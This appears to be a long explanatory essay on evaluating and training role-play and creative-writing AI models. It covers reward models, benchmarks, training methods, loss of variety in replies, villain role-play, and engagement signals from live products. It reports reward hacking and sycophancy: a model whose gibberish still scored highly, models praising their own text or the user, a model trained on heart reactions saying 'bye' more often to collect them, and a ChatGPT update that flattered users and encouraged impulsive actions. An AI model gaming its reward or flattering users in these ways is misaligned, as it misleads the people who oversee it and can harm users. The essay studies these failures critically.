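Reward models that reason before they choose seem to do better on WritingPreferenceBench, but the results in LitBench suggest the opposite. Fein and colleagues trained one generative model to answer only "A" or "B", and it did about as well as the best standard model. When they trained it to write an explanation first, its accuracy fell to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations used for training, and these may not have described why Reddit users liked the stories.

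*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of generative model as training signals for creative writing and reports an advantage for models that only give an answer. Part of that advantage may arise because the reference model used to measure the results also only gives an answer and comes from the same model family.

Explanations don't reliably help, partly because a reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that writes a nonsensical explanation and then guesses will be right half the time. If developers reward the model only for correct verdicts, they also reinforce the nonsensical explanations that came before lucky guesses.

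*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with critiques that people wrote. A helper model learns from these to list the points that a good critique should cover, and a second checks whether the reward model's critique gets each point right, omits it or gets it wrong. The critique's score is 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*), where *m* is the number of correct points, *u* the number missing and *e* the number wrong. The reward model gets credit for its critique only if the verdict is correct.

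In the comparison between Maren's replies E and F, for example, a good critique might mention that F gives the newcomer something to do, shows how Maren thinks, and puts the coins in the wrong place. If the model's critique gets the first point right, leaves out the second and says that F places the coins correctly, it scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. Choosing F would still be correct, but the model would get less credit than if it had found both merits and the mistake.

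The method modestly improved accuracy on writing. A Gemma model of 12 billion parameters scored 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on WQ-Arena, another writing test, compared with 66.7% and 61.9% when training rewarded only correct verdicts in the right format. The critiques also improved. With the full method, GPT-5.5 rated the critique unreliable for 17% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for good critiques.

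The standard model that Fein and colleagues trained only on Reddit stories still did better on LitBench, at 78%. A general reward model has to cover code, safety and much else, and doing well in those areas may not help it judge writing. RM-R1-14B, for instance, scored 81% on the general benchmark RM-Bench but only 65% on LitBench and 59% on WQ-Arena.

The human critiques may be the most useful part of this approach for role-play. Li, Wang and their co-workers had critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, but 3,000 were enough to improve performance. Voters' one-sentence reasons could provide similar material.

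### Building a test of merit

None of these benchmarks directly compares how well a reward model judges faults with how well it judges merit in the same role-play scenes. An evaluator can make this comparison by adapting the earlier test for model judges, which has separate pairs for faults and merit, and matching the replies in each pair more closely.

For the merit set, several current role-play models each write a few replies to the same scene. Three people check the replies against the minimum standard, and the evaluator drops any reply in which any of them finds a serious fault. The evaluator then pairs replies whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%, and keeps the longer reply from winning much more than half the time, as Fein and colleagues did. Each role-play model's replies should also win about half of their pairs, because otherwise a reward model could do well by recognising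 which model wrote each reply.

Ten readers then vote on each pair without seeing the models' names, and the evaluator keeps the pairs on which at least eight agree. If readers had no preference, about 11% of pairs would still pass by chance. WritingPreferenceBench requires only two of three annotators to agree. This rule is much weaker, because two of any three people will pick the same text unless someone calls a tie, so the benchmark filters pairs mostly through its required gap in scores.

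For the fault set, an editor takes sound replies from the same scenes, adds one serious fault to each, such as having Maren send her dead brother to prepare the boat, and pairs each edited reply with its original. The scene, the style and most of the words are the same, so a reward model can succeed only by detecting the fault or some other trace of the edit. If it scores 95% on these pairs and 55% on the merit set, it has mainly learned to detect errors, and more training pairs like A against D won't help. It needs more pairs in which both replies meet the minimum standard.

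At about three minutes per vote, ten readers for each of 400 candidate merit pairs would take 200 hours and cost $3,000 at $15 an hour. If half the pairs are kept, the margin of error on the reward model's overall accuracy is at most about 7 points. With 50 pairs in each of four genres, it is about 14 points per genre, which is precise enough to notice that a model fails at comedy but not to rank models with similar scores. The report should give the number of pairs in each genre and the score of a simple rule that always picks the longer reply.

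Keeping only pairs on which readers agree removes the differences in taste that matter most to some users. In the earlier example of two camps with opposite tastes, reply A wins 58% of votes against reply B. At least eight of ten readers would agree only about 15% of the time, so an evaluator who required that much agreement would discard most such pairs, even though nearly every reader has a strong preference. A reward model trained only on the remaining pairs would learn what almost everyone likes and nothing about what divides readers. The filtering that made RoleRM's training more stable carries the same risk.

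The evaluator should therefore keep the contested pairs as a third set, with a record of who cast each vote. A general reward model should give A and B nearly the same score, since a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of only 0.32. If it scores B far below A, it is treating a minority taste as poor writing. A reward model that takes the user's earlier votes into account should predict which of the two that user will choose.

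## What training on the score does to the writing

Developers can train a role-play model to raise the scores that a judge or reward model gives its replies. The model then learns whatever way of writing scores highest, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose a model can write in a safe style, which has a fault in 2% of replies and delights the user in 5%, or a bold style, which has a fault in 10% and delights the user in 40%. If the score only subtracts one point for each faulty reply, the safe style loses an average of 0.02 points per reply and the bold style loses 0.10. Training on this score will favour the safe style, although it delights the user only an eighth as often.

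Now suppose the score also adds *v* points for a delightful reply, while a fault still loses 1 point. The safe style averages 0.05*v* − 0.02 points per reply and the bold style averages 0.40*v* − 0.10. The bold style scores higher when 0.35*v* is more than 0.08, so a delight must be worth more than about 0.23 of a fault. In the invented vote between Maren's replies E and F, 16 of 20 readers accepted a misplaced coin for a better reply, so for them the delight was worth more than a small fault. It might be worth much less than 0.23 of a serious fault, such as bringing back a dead brother.

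Training on such a score pushes the model to write every reply in whichever of the two styles scores higher, rather than mix them, because each extra bold reply changes the expected score by the same amount. A small error in *v* can therefore switch every reply to the other style.

Comparing replies in pairs avoids having to choose *v*. If a judge prefers delightful replies to sound ones and sound replies to faulty ones, the bold style wins 39% of comparisons with the safe style, loses 12% and ties the rest. But if the judge can't recognise delight, only faults decide the result, and the bold style wins 2% and loses 10%. The judge has to notice at least 23% of the delightful replies for the bold style to win more often than it loses.

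### Combining correctness with appeal

Four recent training methods are meant to reward good writing without ignoring mistakes. In each, the model writes several texts for the same request and learns from them.

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on writing tasks rather than role-play, using several rewards. These included a score from a model trained on human preferences for writing quality and a pass-or-fail check of explicit requirements such as word limits. Model judges provided the two measures of writing in the table.

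| Reward used in training | Writing score (0–10) | Wins against reference texts | Complex instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% |

The second row comes closest to testing fault-based training directly. After training, the model followed complex instructions better but wrote worse. The check covered only requirements stated in the request, so a broader list of role-play faults might have a different effect.

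RLMR lowers the scores of texts that break a requirement by just enough to put them all below the group's average. Suppose Maren's model writes a vivid reply that breaks a rule and scores 8 for quality, and two replies that break no rules, a lively one that scores 7 and a dull one that scores 4. RLMR takes 4 points off the vivid reply, which lowers the average to 5. Only the lively reply is now above average, so training encourages only that one. The requirement therefore works as a minimum standard, because high quality can't make up for breaking it.

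RLMR can still reward dullness when no reply is both lively and correct. If the vivid reply that breaks a rule scores 8 and two dull replies score 4 each, RLMR subtracts 5.5 points from the vivid reply, and the average falls to 3.5. Both dull replies are now above average, so training makes them more likely. The list of violations therefore has to be short. If it included misplaced coins, training would always make reply F less likely.

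*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative reward model that compares two texts and scores both. The model being trained writes 16 texts, and the method picks one at random as the opponent for the others. A text earns +1 for beating the opponent and −1 otherwise. The opponents improve along with the model, so the model can't keep earning points by beating weak writing. If nearly all the texts win or nearly all lose, the method drops the group because the opponent was probably unusually weak or strong.

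For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model with a standard reward model. Its writing turned into gibberish but still scored 8.87 out of 10 on a public benchmark, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. The team's own evaluation model, which they had trained on human judgments, scored the gibberish well below Writing-Zero's texts.

Before either reward model was used for training, the standard one matched people's preferences in creative writing 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise one. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of texts evidently doesn't show how reliable it will remain once a model is trained to exploit it. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise comparisons may not be the only reason the pairwise version did better.

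*CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for role-play. A judge reads 16 candidate replies together and scores them relative to one another, and a separate penalty discourages long replies. Scoring each reply alone is risky because common training algorithms divide the differences in score by the spread of the scores. If 16 replies are equally good but the judge's scores vary slightly by chance, this step turns the random variation into full-sized rewards and penalties. In a test on 50 conversations with five replies each, scoring replies together raised the judges' correlation with people's judgments by 15–25%.

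In UniCreative, Wei and colleagues have a model write new criteria for each request before their judge compares two texts. The winner gets 2 points and the loser gets −2. The method then subtracts up to 5 points for a bad length, and another 5 if the writing model plans a short text or fails to plan a long one. Here too, following the rules counts for more than the quality of the writing. A poem that wins its comparison but was written from a plan scores −3, lower than the −2 for a losing poem written without one, even though the judge never sees the plan.

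### What human readers found

Jia and colleagues had readers judge Writing-R1, which was trained with the same method as Writing-Zero but started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Comparison | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 against its starting model | 166 texts | 47 better, 106 the same, 13 worse |
| Writing-R1 against training with a standard reward | 166 texts | 28 better, 120 the same, 18 worse |
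| RLMR against the quality reward alone | 200 texts | RLMR won 45.5% |
| RLMR against the average of two rewards | 200 texts | RLMR won 33.5% |
| CPO against its starting model and against standard training | 50 scenarios of 15 turns per comparison | CPO ahead in both |
| UniCreative | No human ratings of its texts | Scored by models |

Training clearly improved Writing-R1, but its lead over the model trained with the standard reward is less certain. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18% of the time.

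RLMR's abstract gives a much higher human win rate of 72.75%. That is exactly 45.5% plus half of the remaining comparisons, which is fair only if all of those were ties. RLMR's 33.5% win rate against averaged rewards could be a clear lead or a narrow one, depending on how many of the other comparisons were ties and how many were losses.

CPO is the only one of the four that people judged on role-play. Three graduate students preferred it, but by a smaller margin than the model judge did, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.473). The test also used the same character profiles as the training, so it doesn't show how CPO would handle a new character like Maren. On CharacterEval, an existing role-play benchmark, CPO raised one model's average from 3.29 to 3.36, but two other models scored the same as before reinforcement learning, 3.38 and 3.20.

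### Fewer kinds of reply

A model can improve on average while its replies become more alike. Many training methods try to limit this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the best strategy is to multiply the starting model's odds of writing one reply rather than another by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the first reply's reward minus the second's.

Training on the score can turn a slight preference into a near-total one. Suppose raters choose a familiar reply over an equally good unusual one 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the model originally wrote both replies equally often and β is 0.05, training pushes the odds to about 55 to 1 in favor of the familiar reply. The unusual reply then appears less than 2% of the time, although raters chose it 45% of the time.

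MiniMax describes this narrowing, in which models converge on a few "safe" patterns, as the main risk of training role-play models on preferences. Its engineers track the entropy of the model's output and stop training when it drops sharply. They find that role-play models often overfit by the second pass through the training data. Narrowing matters to the company commercially because even niche characters on its apps have loyal users who come for their peculiarities.

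Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. If Maren's model gives four kinds of answer equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one kind 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. In practice, developers calculate entropy over the next word, which is a weaker check because a model could keep its entropy high by phrasing "wait until morning" in 50 different ways while giving only one kind of answer.

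A model becomes more predictable when it stops making random mistakes, so a fall in entropy isn't always bad. Wei and colleagues report that entropy fell throughout training in all three of their models, and interpret this as the models settling on what the criteria reward. Readers would have to compare several texts written for the same request to find out whether good ideas disappeared too.

Studies of written fiction suggest that different companies' models also resemble one another. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, researchers from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 AI-written stories and found that they clustered. The stories over-explained their themes and had tidy, single plots, while protagonists in human-written stories made more morally ambiguous choices. Each model's stories still had distinctive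 features, such as GPT's dream sequences.

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) looks at the characters in such stories. It uses more concrete categories than the usual "flat" and "round" because they are easier for a model to apply. For example, a "stylized" character fits a type, as Albus Dumbledore fits the wise sage, while a "natural" one like Molly Weasley has a believable mixture of humour, pride and fear. Across thousands of stories, the study examined eight aspects of character, including whether people change and whether they keep some mystery. *Why AI fiction still feels flat*, a news summary, reports that AI still relied on familiar patterns and wrote characters who lacked mystery and complexity.

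A lack of mystery would especially hurt role-play. If Maren explains her brother's death in her second reply, the newcomer has nothing left to find out. But neither study of fiction shows that training on preferences caused the sameness, because neither compares the same model before and after that training.

### Villains and selfish characters

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can play bad people. Eighteen models played 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model listed every inconsistency with the character's description and rated its severity from 1 to 5.

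| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed characters and selfish ones, so the models start to struggle well before the characters are outright evil. A longer 2025 version by Yi and colleagues describes a scene in which the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at villains, wrote a battle of wits with "calculated smiles and subtle provocations".

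The scores are based on faults. Each character starts with 5 points and loses half the total severity of its faults, plus a tenth of the severity of the worst one. It gains 0.15 points per turn, so four extra turns make up for a single minor fault. A consistent but boring villain loses no points, so the study shows that models make more mistakes with morally bad characters, but not whether readers enjoy those characters less.

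Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and kind, for models' poor performance as villains. They point out that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top in general chat but 16th of 18 at playing villains. But they didn't compare any model before and after safety training, and some of their numbers don't fit the explanation. Villains described as loyal had a higher average penalty (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33), and safety training shouldn't make loyalty harder to play than cruelty. These averages cast doubt on the explanation but don't refute it, because each character has several traits and only 23 villains were loyal.

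*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested characters' decisions instead of their style. Its nearly 24,000 dilemmas set a character's values against ordinary ethics. For instance, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a small problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of 17 models chose the option that fit the character's values in fewer than half of the dilemmas. The rates ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and they changed little when the dilemmas were harder.

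However, GPT-4o generated the characters' values to conflict with ethics. A conscientious compliance officer would report the problem, so a model that reports it may be playing the part well. Lai and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on answers that follow the role made models side with their characters more often. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but not that safety training caused it.

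### Finding the cause

Safety training, preference data and fault scoring could all make characters tamer, but they should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What should suffer most | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Selfish, cruel or deceitful characters | Compare one model before and after safety training |
| Preference data | Unusual replies from any character | Train copies of one model on different readers' votes |
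| Fault scoring | Specific details and risky choices in any scene | Train copies with and without credit for merit |

The villain study fits the first row best, although safety-trained judges could also misread convincing deceit as a fault. RLMR's experiment supports the third row, since training on requirements alone made the writing worse. Some of the blandness may predate this training. Wei and colleagues attribute it to how language models learn to predict likely words. Villains are also scarce in fiction, making up only 2.6% of the portrayals from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, so models have probably had fewer examples of them to learn from.

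A developer needs to know the cause because each cause has a different remedy. Relaxing safety training might make a villain more convincing, but it would not help Maren if she is dull because the score penalises every invented detail. Readers would also have to judge the results of each test for both enjoyment and consistency.

### When appeal is all that counts

Rewarding only appealing writing can make a model worse at doing what the user asked. In the RLMR experiment, the model trained on quality alone had the highest reward during training, but its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens and it followed instructions less well. When a user asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, it wrote a warm letter but left out the opening sentence that the user had required word for word.

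Training on Jia and colleagues' standard reward also made the model praise its own writing. Explanations of how well the text met the request took up 22% of its average response, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero. In role-play, a model is more likely to praise the user. In the PRISM-X experiment, for example, models became more flattering after training on people's ratings.

Maren might then answer the newcomer like this: *The storm weeps against the glass like a widow who has forgotten her own name. Something ancient stirs in Maren's sea-grey eyes.* "In eleven years, nobody has asked me that. You see right into people, don't you?" A judge looking for rich language and emotion could easily score this above reply A, the one with the coins and kettle. Some users would enjoy one reply like this, but by the tenth compliment Maren would no longer match the character described on her card.

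Such habits tend to appear late in training because the replies by then differ less in quality, so the judge's errors account for more of the difference in their scores. Suppose the replies' true quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point at first. Half of the variance in scores then comes from quality. If training removes the weak replies and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25, about 94% of the variance comes from the judge's errors. Further training then mostly teaches the model to exploit those errors, which is over-optimisation. The best protection is a judge that can tell an excellent reply from a good one.

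A length penalty stops only one way of exploiting the judge, because a short reply can still be ornate or flattering.

### Checks during training

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. At several checkpoints, readers should compare new replies from the current model with those from the starting model, without knowing which is which. About 200 independent votes are usually enough to detect a 60% win rate. The scenes should use characters that were not in the training data, including some who are selfish or cruel.

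To check diversity, an evaluator can have each checkpoint write 20 replies to each of 50 scenes. A reader discards any replies that fail the minimum standard and sorts the rest for each scene by what the character does, such as offering tea or accusing the newcomer. The measure is the chance that the character does the same thing in two randomly chosen replies to a scene. This chance is 25% if four kinds of reply are equally common, and 73% if one kind makes up 85% of the replies and the other three make up 5% each.

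The average rating can rise even when the best writing disappears. Suppose 20% of replies get a 5 before training, 60% get a 3 and 20% get a 2, for an average of 3.2. After training, 30% get a 4, 68% get a 3 and 2% get a 2. The average is now 3.28, but no reply gets a 5. Evaluators should therefore report the share of top ratings alongside the average and the fault rate. If the ratings are independent, about 200 rated replies from each version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 20% to 10%.

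A second model judge can score far more replies than people can read. It should come from a different company than the training judge, play no part in training, and first pass a test on merit pairs like those in WritingPreferenceBench. If the training score keeps rising while the second judge's score stays flat, the model has probably started to exploit the training judge. Readers should then compare replies from the latest checkpoint with replies from the one just before the scores diverged. If they have no preference, the developer should keep the checkpoint with more varied replies.

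## Reading users' behaviour in a live product

After release, a role-play product can record what every user does with every reply. These records cover far more conversations than readers could judge, and they come from people who are there for the story. But nobody has asked these users a question, so the evaluator has to work out what they meant when they pressed a button or closed the app.

| What the product records | Why it might be a good sign | What else it might mean |
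|---|---|---|
| A regenerated reply | The scene matters enough to perfect | The reply was wrong or dull |
| A like or heart | The reply was moving or funny | The reply was flattering, or the user was saying goodbye |
| An edited reply | The user thought it was worth repairing | The model keeps getting the same fact wrong |
| A long session | The user was absorbed | The replies were long, or the app was open on a table |
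| Many turns | There was always something to answer | The user had to keep correcting the character |
| A return visit | The user wants to know what happens next | Habit, loneliness or a notification |

Regenerating a reply is the hardest user behaviour to interpret. MiniMax sees a cluster of regenerations around a confession as users perfecting the moment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chatbot app Chai, counted every regeneration as a failure. An evaluator can check 100 regenerated replies for serious faults. If 30 have one, faults can explain at most 30 of the regenerations, and users had some other reason for the remaining 70.

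Edits are more informative because they show what the user wanted instead. A user who changes only "table" to "bench" in reply F has corrected the misplaced coin and kept Maren's test of the wind.

### Comparing two models on real users

Behaviour also depends on the season, the app's design and who is online. A randomised test separates the model's effect from these influences. The evaluator first chooses one main outcome, such as the share of users who come back a week later, and fixes the length of the test. The software then assigns each user at random to the old or the new model and keeps them there. The evaluator compares everyone in the two groups, including people who left on the first day, because a model that bored most users and thrilled a few would look excellent if only those who stayed were counted.

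A live test comparing two models has to keep everything else the same, including how quickly replies arrive. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to a chatbot's replies, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. A slower model could therefore get worse results even if it writes better.

Suppose 10,000 users are given the old model and another 10,000 the new one, and 30% of the first group and 32% of the second return. The new model leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The test would need about 33,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point lead.

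Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of such tests. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. "Breadth" is the share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged over all users. "Depth" is the average total engagement of those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the model they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement came from letting the characters send pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, rather than from better writing.

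Depth can fall even when nobody is worse off. Suppose 200 people in the old group talk to a character for an average of 30 minutes. In the new group, 200 people do the same and another 50 try it for five minutes each. Average time among those who engaged drops to 25 minutes. A worse model could likewise raise depth by driving away casual users. Evaluators should therefore also report total engagement divided by the number of people in the group, including those who never engaged.

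MiniMax's live tests were slow, and long-term users disliked hearing a familiar character in a new voice. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old version by hand. To avoid this, the company ran tests only on characters that the users had never met, which took a lot of engineering.

Comparing models on new characters is fairer, but it mostly tests first impressions. MiniMax says that people stay for a stable emotional connection, which takes longer to form. Existing users' complaints are also evidence about quality. If Maren has spoken in short, dry sentences for 200 turns, a more eloquent Maren is out of character, even if readers of a single scene would prefer that version. It would make sense to compare models on new characters, let people in existing stories decide when to switch, and count how many switch back.

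### Filtering the signals

MiniMax also trains its models on behaviour, but found the raw signals too noisy to use directly. Models that learned from them either copied extreme material, such as clickbait, or produced more average output. The signals come from a large team of annotators who use the app in place of ordinary users. MiniMax groups the annotators by how active they are, how they play and when they are online, to correct for differences between groups. Otherwise a model given more late-night players might look better only because those players stay longer.

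The company then estimates which signals matter on their own and which matter only in combination, and removes outliers. Finally, it applies its quality minimum, because people sometimes keep playing with text that is broken but funny. The company calls this procedure causal, but grouping can only correct for recorded differences, while random assignment also balances unrecorded ones.

From this analysis MiniMax concluded that session time predicts satisfaction well and that the number of turns is a weaker, noisier signal. This is plausible, because a satisfied user may spend two minutes on one line of Maren's, while a bored one may send ten quick messages trying to get a scene started. But longer replies also increase session time. For a user who reads 250 words a minute, an extra 100 words per reply adds 12 minutes to a session of 30 replies, even if the user enjoys none of them.

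MiniMax is reporting on its own product. It gives no figures for any of these findings and doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction. Annotators whose job is to chat may also stop for different reasons than customers do.

### Longer conversations and return visits

The Chai study remains one of the few public tests of what happens when developers reward different behaviours, although it is old and its 6-billion-parameter chatbot would be too outdated to release today. Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models on users' conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third whether both would happen. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Each new user talked to one version for 30 days.

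| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. A 30.3% rise in retention, for example, would take it from 10% of users to about 13%. The reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The combined reward scored higher than the second one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

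Regenerations, a sign of bad replies, fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so the fall can't explain why retention differed. Perhaps the first reward model favoured replies that prompt an answer, such as questions and cliffhangers, which prolong a conversation without making it memorable.

Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on star ratings. Rewarding replies likely to get at least two or three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while aiming for four stars lengthened them by only about 1%, which could be chance. They suggest that avoiding poor replies matters more than seeking the best ones. But the rating scale may also explain the result. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so four stars mostly meant that a reply was acceptable. Users had no way to mark a reply as exceptional, so a reward model trained on their ratings couldn't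 learn to recognise one.

Other early work also found that users who have longer conversations don't necessarily return more often. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, the people with the longest conversations came back less often. This is only a correlation, and they may have wanted different things from the people who returned most. Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), argues that retention may not capture what developers care about either, and uses the average time spent per visiting user. Each of these measures can favour a different model.

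### When models learn to collect approval

Meta tested a more direct signal, the heart reaction, in its general assistant. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model partly to earn them. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts got 28% more of them, and role-play was among the uses with the largest gains. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

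The model had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In role-play, the same habit would make Maren say goodbye to the newcomer in the middle of the storm.

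Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That may only mean that enthusiastic people are more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The live test counted hearts but did not measure whether people returned.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions to characters' replies. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but to the final answer or a friendly farewell. Reactions also varied with the type of conversation, so a reward model could score well by identifying romantic conversations instead of assessing the reply. Meta therefore used predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

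Version 12, the one release that failed, shows how to spot such a problem early. Before release, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations by Meta's own testers, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

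Rewarding agreement can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and first tried different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only replies that users would agree with raised the predicted chance of a return visit almost as much as rewarding a mixture of 26 signals. Users also showed fewer signs of distress, so evaluators tracking only these two measures would have considered the change a success. But users' messages also got shorter, which the researchers attribute to users confiding less.

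They then released a model trained on the mixture, which included signs that users were gaining insight or acting on it. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. The test didn't measure their symptoms, so it can't show whether they got better.

OpenAI had a more public failure with ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside several other changes. The updated model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users in a live test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged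 impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a release over testers' concerns even when the live results are good. A role-play developer could adopt the same rule, since a few people reading whole sessions may notice, long before the return rate falls, that every character has started to admire the user.

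### What people like and what they keep wanting

Even a perfect record of what users do would not show whether they are glad they did it. Someone may stay up until two because Maren ends every message by revealing only part of a secret, then wish the next morning that they had gone to bed earlier.

The best evidence for such a gap comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal, with claims of feelings and of interest in a relationship, and others cool and formal. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

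In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points. Attachment, however, increased. When conversations ended, people who talked to the warm versions were an average of 6 points sadder than people who talked to the cool versions, and the gap grew over the month. They also felt better understood, but that feeling faded. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to wellbeing.

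Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. The chatbot also wasn't playing a character, and people talked to it because the researchers asked them to. Still, a preference test based on first sessions would have recorded the 11-point lead and missed most of what followed. Participants also liked extreme warmth less than moderate warmth, which a test comparing only warm with cool would not show.

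*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where role-play is common, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the study was not an experiment, so people who became lonelier during the year may have turned to chatbots for that reason. The 63% who didn't answer again may also have fared differently. The paper also cites studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and helped people feel heard.

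### How much a user's choice should count

One reply is that adults can decide for themselves how to spend an evening. People don't expect a thriller to improve their wellbeing, or call it a failure because it kept them up too late. A company that overrides its users' choices because it thinks they would want something else on reflection may just be imposing its own taste. A lonely person who enjoys an hour with Maren may also have no better way to spend it.

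This is a good argument against using wellbeing as a score for writing, because a story can be very good without changing how happy people are. It is a weaker defence of return visits as a measure of quality, because a developer who trains a model to bring people back has influenced the choice they then cite as proof. The argument also doesn't apply to teenagers, who use these apps in large numbers.

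Asking users later what they think of their time with the product respects their choices better than counting visits or guessing what is good for them. If someone says a week later that staying up late to chat was worth it, the evaluator has no reason to disagree. Wellbeing can then serve as a limit, so that a model that does measurable harm isn't released, however much people like it.

### A live test that asks again later

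Researchers could run such a test by recruiting adult volunteers who are new to the app and randomly assigning them to model A, model B or a group without a chatbot. The third group is necessary because comparing A with B can't reveal harm that both cause. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a control group play word games while others talked to the companion app Replika for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games once they were no longer being asked to.

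The two chatbot groups would play the same new characters for four weeks, as often as they liked. The app would record return visits, session time, edits and regenerated replies. Each type of question would have its own schedule.

| When | What to ask or measure |
|---|---|
| After a session | How much did you enjoy it? |
| The next day and a week later | Are you glad you spent that time? What do you remember from the story? |
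| Every week | Sadness when conversations end, reliance on the character |
| Before the test, at the end and four weeks later | Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence, problematic use |

The question about memory is meant to detect merit. People may remember the coin on the windowsill, but they rarely remember a reply because it had no mistakes. The last row follows *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which measures loneliness and actual isolation separately because a person can have one without the other.

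The delayed answers can change which model wins. Suppose two models are each given to 1,000 users. 500 return to model A, and 60% of them are glad of the time they spent, while 400 return to model B, and 80% are glad. B then has more returning users who are glad of the time they spent, by 320 to 300. That lead is too small to be conclusive with groups of this size, but it is reason enough not to declare A the winner on return visits alone.

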